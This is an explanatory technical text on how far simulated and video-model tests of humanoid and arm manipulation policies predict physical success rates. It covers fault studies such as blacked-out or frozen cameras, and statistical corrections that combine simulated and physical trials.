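*LocoManiLab* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared three policies on a humanoid robot. Each policy attempted each of three tasks 20 times in simulation and 10 times on the physical robot, giving 180 simulated and 90 physical trials in total. The table shows success rates in per cent, with simulation first and the physical robot second.

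| Policy | Opening a fridge | Carrying a cup | Moving boxes at a conveyor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XR-1 | 100 / 80 | 85 / 70 | 45 / 60 | 76.7 / 70.0 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 55 / 50 | 80 / 60 | 25 / 50 | 53.3 / 53.3 |
| Fast-WAM | 45 / 40 | 85 / 50 | 20 / 50 | 50.0 / 46.7 |

The policies rank in the same order by average success in simulation and in physical trials, but three policies would match by chance one time in six. Even the gap between XR-1 and Fast-WAM in physical trials, 21 successes to 14 in 30 trials each, could be chance (p of about 0.1). The simulated and physical averages are also close because large errors cancel. The simulator overestimated success by 15 to 35 points on the cup task and underestimated it by 15 to 30 points on the conveyor task. The correlation between simulated and physical results (r) is 0.99 over the three averages, but only 0.68 over the nine combinations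 of policy and task.

Wang and colleagues also trained each policy separately for the two settings, using simulated demonstrations for the simulated tests and real demonstrations for the real ones. The comparison therefore concerns the training methods more than any particular trained policy.

A ranking of policies that is correct in ordinary scenes may not hold in altered ones. In LocoManiLab's larger simulated tests, XR-1 averaged 80.2% on familiar tasks and another policy, DM0.5, averaged 77.9%. With the strongest changes to lighting, textures, cameras and distractors, DM0.5 led 62.8% to 55.0%. The physical trials used only unaltered scenes, so they do not test whether the ranking would also reverse on the physical robot.

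### Predicting the success rate itself

In Hickok's comparison, the simulator overestimated every policy by 9 to 31 points, so subtracting the same amount from every score would not correct them. One cause was that the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robot easily knocked it out of place. Another was that many of the larger objects were smaller in simulation than in reality.

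Hickok recommends treating simulated success rates as upper bounds, which fits these five policies but isn't a general rule, as LocoManiLab's conveyor task shows. In *ROBOSNAP*, Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026) also found that simulation could overestimate or underestimate physical success. Their method builds a simulated scene from a single photograph. They fine-tuned π0.5 on real demonstrations, tested it in 30 physical trials on each of ten tasks, and repeated the tasks in the generated scenes. On the task with the highest physical success rate, the policy succeeded in 73.3% of simulated trials and 50.0% of physical trials. On another task, it succeeded in 13.3% of simulated trials and 23.3% of physical trials.

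ROBOSNAP reports r = 0.887 and an MMRV of 0.0066, both calculated across tasks instead of policies. These results show that simulated scores can be used to identify which tasks are hard for π0.5, but not whether they can be used to choose between π0.5 and another policy. With ten tasks, the approximate interval for r is 0.58 to 0.97, and two of the tasks are not fully independent because they are consecutive stages of one longer task.

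Hickok made a similar comparison with more trials, using one version of GR00T N1.6 trained on real demonstrations and run on the robot, and another trained on simulated demonstrations and run in simulation. Across 906 matched trials, their success rates for 15 combinations of task and object type had a correlation of 0.86. The types of failure also changed in similar ways. With familiar objects, most failures on the placement tasks came from imprecise placement (69% on the robot and 62% in simulation). With unfamiliar kinds of object, most came from choosing the wrong object or failing to grasp it (74% and 93%). This time the success rate was lower in simulation (45%) than on the robot (61%), but the two versions had different training data, so the simulator may not be the cause.

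A success rate also can't predict another unless both count the same event. Abuelsamen found that 98 of 113 papers on robot hands state a success criterion, and that no two state the same one. In LocoManiLab, software judged the simulated trials and a person judged the physical ones.

### Testing inside a video model

Researchers can test a policy in a learned video model instead of a physics simulator. The policy receives an image and plans a motion, the video model generates the images that should follow, and the policy plans again from those images. A person or another model then judges whether the generated video shows the robot completing the task. Google DeepMind has tested its Gemini Robotics policies this way in its video model Veo. The method needs no hand-built scene, but it depends on the video model correctly predicting when a grasp would slip or a box would tip.

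Jain and colleagues found that openly available video models do not reliably reproduce physical contact and so give poor estimates of a policy's performance. Hickok cites a 2026 study which found that released models often predict success for motions that failed on a real robot.

This kind of error affects the three predictions differently. Suppose the video model turns a share e of all failures into successes and leaves the real successes alone. A policy with a true success rate p then scores

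p + e(1 − p)

With e = 0.5, half of a policy's real failures are scored as successes, so a policy that succeeds 80% of the time scores 90%, and one that succeeds 40% of the time scores 70%. The ranking is still correct, but the gap shrinks from 40 points to 20. If a camera fault lowered the better policy's true success rate from 80% to 20%, its score would fall only from 90% to 60%, a drop of 30 points instead of 60. The ranking can also be wrong if the model makes one policy's failures look like successes more often than another's. For example, a policy that drops objects might have its score inflated more than one that never reaches them.

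### Correcting simulated scores with a few physical trials

A large set of simulated trials gives a precise success rate that may be biased, while a small set of physical trials gives an unbiased but imprecise one. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for combining the two, and the SureSim project applies it to robot policies.

The tester runs N scenes in simulation and a further n scenes both in simulation and on the robot. For each scene, f is the simulated outcome and Y the physical one, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The estimate of the physical success rate is

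p̂ = (1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Yⱼ − fⱼ)

The first term is the simulated success rate, and the second estimates the simulator's bias from the paired scenes. The biases cancel on average, however poor the simulator is. The variance is

Var(p̂) = Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated scenes. It is then tested in 50 further scenes, once in simulation and once physically in each. Both trials succeed in 24 scenes, only the simulated one succeeds in 10, only the physical one succeeds in 1, and both fail in 15. The corrected estimate of the physical success rate is 70% + (1 − 10)/50 = 52%, with a standard error of 6.3 points. The 50 physical trials alone give 50%, with a standard error of 7.1 points. The simulated trials add about as much information as 13 more physical trials would.

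The improvement is small because the second term still depends on only 50 pairs. The tester can do better by giving the simulation a weight λ:

p̂ = (1/n) Σ Yⱼ + λ[(1/N) Σ fᵢ − (1/n) Σ fⱼ]

With λ = 0 the simulation has no effect, and λ = 1 gives the earlier formula. When N is very large, the best choice of λ reduces the variance to

(1 − ρ²) Var(Y)/n

where ρ is the correlation between the simulated and physical outcomes of the same scene. In the example ρ is 0.6 and the best λ is 0.64. The standard error falls to 5.7 points, which would otherwise take about 76 physical trials.

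Hickok's results give a rough estimate of the benefit with a real simulator. Of the 225 pairs, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only on the robot. Var(Y − f) is 0.254 and Var(Y) is 0.228, so the unweighted correction would be slightly less precise than using the physical trials alone. The correlation ρ between paired outcomes is 0.46, so the best weight would reduce the variance by about a fifth, making 45 physical trials as precise as about 57 without the simulator. These figures combine five policies, whose simulated and physical outcomes matched in 56% to 91% of pairs, so the benefit for a single policy could be larger or smaller.

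The same simulator had a correlation of 0.90 across policies. A simulator can therefore rank policies well and still save few physical trials, because it often gets individual scenes wrong.

The correction is valid only if the physical scenes are a random sample from the distribution that the claim covers. If the operator chooses the easiest 50 scenes, p̂ will be too high. A correction measured with working cameras also can't be reused for a frozen camera, because the simulator's bias may change with the fault.

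### The cost of a fault

Two of the fault studies described earlier also included physical trials. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh and colleagues trained π0.5 on 100 demonstrations of a real WidowX arm putting a block in a bowl. They ran ten trials per condition, with each fault present from the start of the trial. The table compares the physical and simulated results for policies with proprioception.

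| Condition | Simulation | Robot | 95% interval for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.1% | 10 of 10 | 72–100% |
| Scene camera black | 28.9% | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| Scene camera frozen | 5.8% | 5 of 10 | 24–76% |
| Wrist camera black | 13.1% | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 3.6% | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |

Losing the wrist camera severely reduced performance both in simulation and on the robot. But blacking out the scene camera lowered performance by 64 points in simulation and only 10 on the robot, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The tasks were different and the policies were trained separately, so the comparison can't show that the simulator's physics or images caused the difference. It does show that the drop measured on LIBERO did not predict the drop for this robot and task.

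Proprioception helped both in simulation and on the physical robot, and it helped more on the robot. Without it, π0.5 failed all ten physical trials with the scene camera blacked out. Freezing the scene camera's image was worse than blacking it out, as in simulation, but the difference on the robot could be chance (five successes with freezing, nine with blackout, p = 0.14).

Side effects on the physical arm matched the simulation less well. Two of the nine successful trials with a black scene camera included contact with another object, which never happened with working cameras. Freezing often drove the joints close to their limits in simulation, but measurements on the physical arm did not consistently show this. The physical arm's controller limited the size of each step and kept the joints inside a safety margin, which may explain the difference. Simulated tests without such safeguards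 can overstate a hazard.

*LIBERO-VPro* includes 200 physical trials on a Franka arm, with two policies, two tasks and five conditions. In the pick-and-place task, the arm must grasp, transfer and place an object. In the other task, it only has to move a box from one side to the other. In the stale condition, the scene camera's images arrived one planning cycle late. In the contradictory condition, the researchers hid the target from the scene camera but left it visible to the wrist camera. Each entry is the number of successes in ten trials.

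| Condition | π0.5, pick and place | π0.5, move | LaWAM, pick and place | LaWAM, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Scene camera black | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Scene camera stale | 2 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Cameras contradict each other | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distractor in the target's usual place | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Blacking out the scene camera lowered π0.5's success rate by 10 percentage points in one laboratory's WidowX task and by 90 to 100 points in another's Franka tasks. In LIBERO-VPro's simulation, the drop was 54 points, and π0.5 still succeeded in 43% of trials with only the wrist camera. The laboratories' results may differ because the wrist camera could see the block and bowl from the start in the WidowX task but could not see the target in the Franka tasks. Testers could check this by recording what each camera shows at the start of every trial.

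The effect of a stale image depended on the task. π0.5 lost 80 points on pick-and-place and none on the simpler move, compared with an average loss of 76 points in simulation. The simulated average also covers longer delays, frozen images and replays of old ones, so it doesn't exactly predict the effect of a one-cycle delay.

Across all eight combinations of policy and fault, the correlation between simulated and physical losses is −0.4, with an approximate interval from −0.9 to 0.5. This comparison uses the matching simulated conditions and averages the two physical tasks. The simulated tests correctly predicted that each of these faults would be serious, but they did not usefully predict which would be worst. Many physical scores were at or near zero, which leaves little variation to predict.

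The researchers also chose only conditions that had severely reduced performance in simulation, so their trials can only show whether those conditions are also harmful in the real world. To learn whether conditions that seemed harmless in simulation, such as masking the target, are in fact harmless, testers would have to try some of them too.

*ROBOSNAP* reports physical results for milder changes. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of π0.5 on the same ten tasks under six scene variations, with 300 trials per version and condition. One version learned only from real demonstrations, and the other from a mixture in which 40% of the demonstrations were simulated.

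| Change | Real data only: success | Loss | With simulated data: success | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | | 41.7% | |
| Background objects | 29.0% | 3.7 | 39.0% | 2.7 |
| Lighting | 26.3% | 6.4 | 37.3% | 4.4 |
| Table texture | 25.7% | 7.0 | 35.0% | 6.7 |
| Objects moved by up to 10 cm | 16.7% | 16.0 | 33.0% | 8.7 |
| Camera moved | 13.3% | 19.4 | 31.7% | 10.0 |
| Arm's starting pose | 5.7% | 27.0 | 23.3% | 18.4 |

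Changes to the starting pose and camera position reduced success the most, as in the simulated LIBERO-Plus tests. For the version trained only on real data, they removed 83% and 59% of the clean success rate, respectively, compared with average losses of about 66% and 68% in LIBERO-Plus. Lighting had a small effect, as it did for π0.5 in RoboLab. Simulated tests may therefore be a reasonable guide to which broad kinds of scene variation deserve attention, but this is weak evidence because the policies and the ranges of variation differed.

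### From the laboratory to regular use

Simulated tests can also hide the effects of slow computation. GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on LIBERO-PRO, but simulators commonly pause while a language model computes. Hickok makes this point with reference to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, a 2026 report by the Chinese company SenseTime and partners. In the physical SO-101 trials, the arm also waited while the model computed, and the time limit didn't count the wait. A typical trial took 197 seconds with the language-model controller and 38 with Galaxea 0.5 alone. Nothing on the table moved during the wait, but on the conveyor that Xu and colleagues used, waiting for each new plan was enough to make π0 miss every object.

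All the comparisons above use laboratory trials as their measure of real-world performance, not failure records from robots in regular use. Without a laboratory's reset after every trial, one failure can cause the next, for example when a dropped object blocks the workspace. Suppose a policy succeeds 95% of the time after a success but only 50% of the time after a failure. Its long-run success rate s then satisfies

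s = 0.95s + 0.5(1 − s)

which gives 91%. A laboratory that cleared the table every time would measure 95%.

Accident records alone can't show how well test scores predict real-world failures. Suh and colleagues cite an analysis of 303 incidents between people and robots, in which unexpected activation accounted for more than 60%. Such records show how people are harmed, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of attempts or hours of operation. To connect that rate to a test score, an operator would need to know which policy was running and whether a camera or another part had failed.

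Even a complete record of successes and failures might reveal little about how much a fault lowers the success rate. Suppose a camera freezes in 2% of attempts. If a test predicts that the success rate in those attempts will fall by 10 percentage points and it actually falls by 70, the overall success rate will be only 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 points lower than predicted. An operator could easily miss that difference, although the frozen camera might cause the most dangerous failures. To check the prediction, the operator would need to log camera faults alongside the outcome of each attempt.
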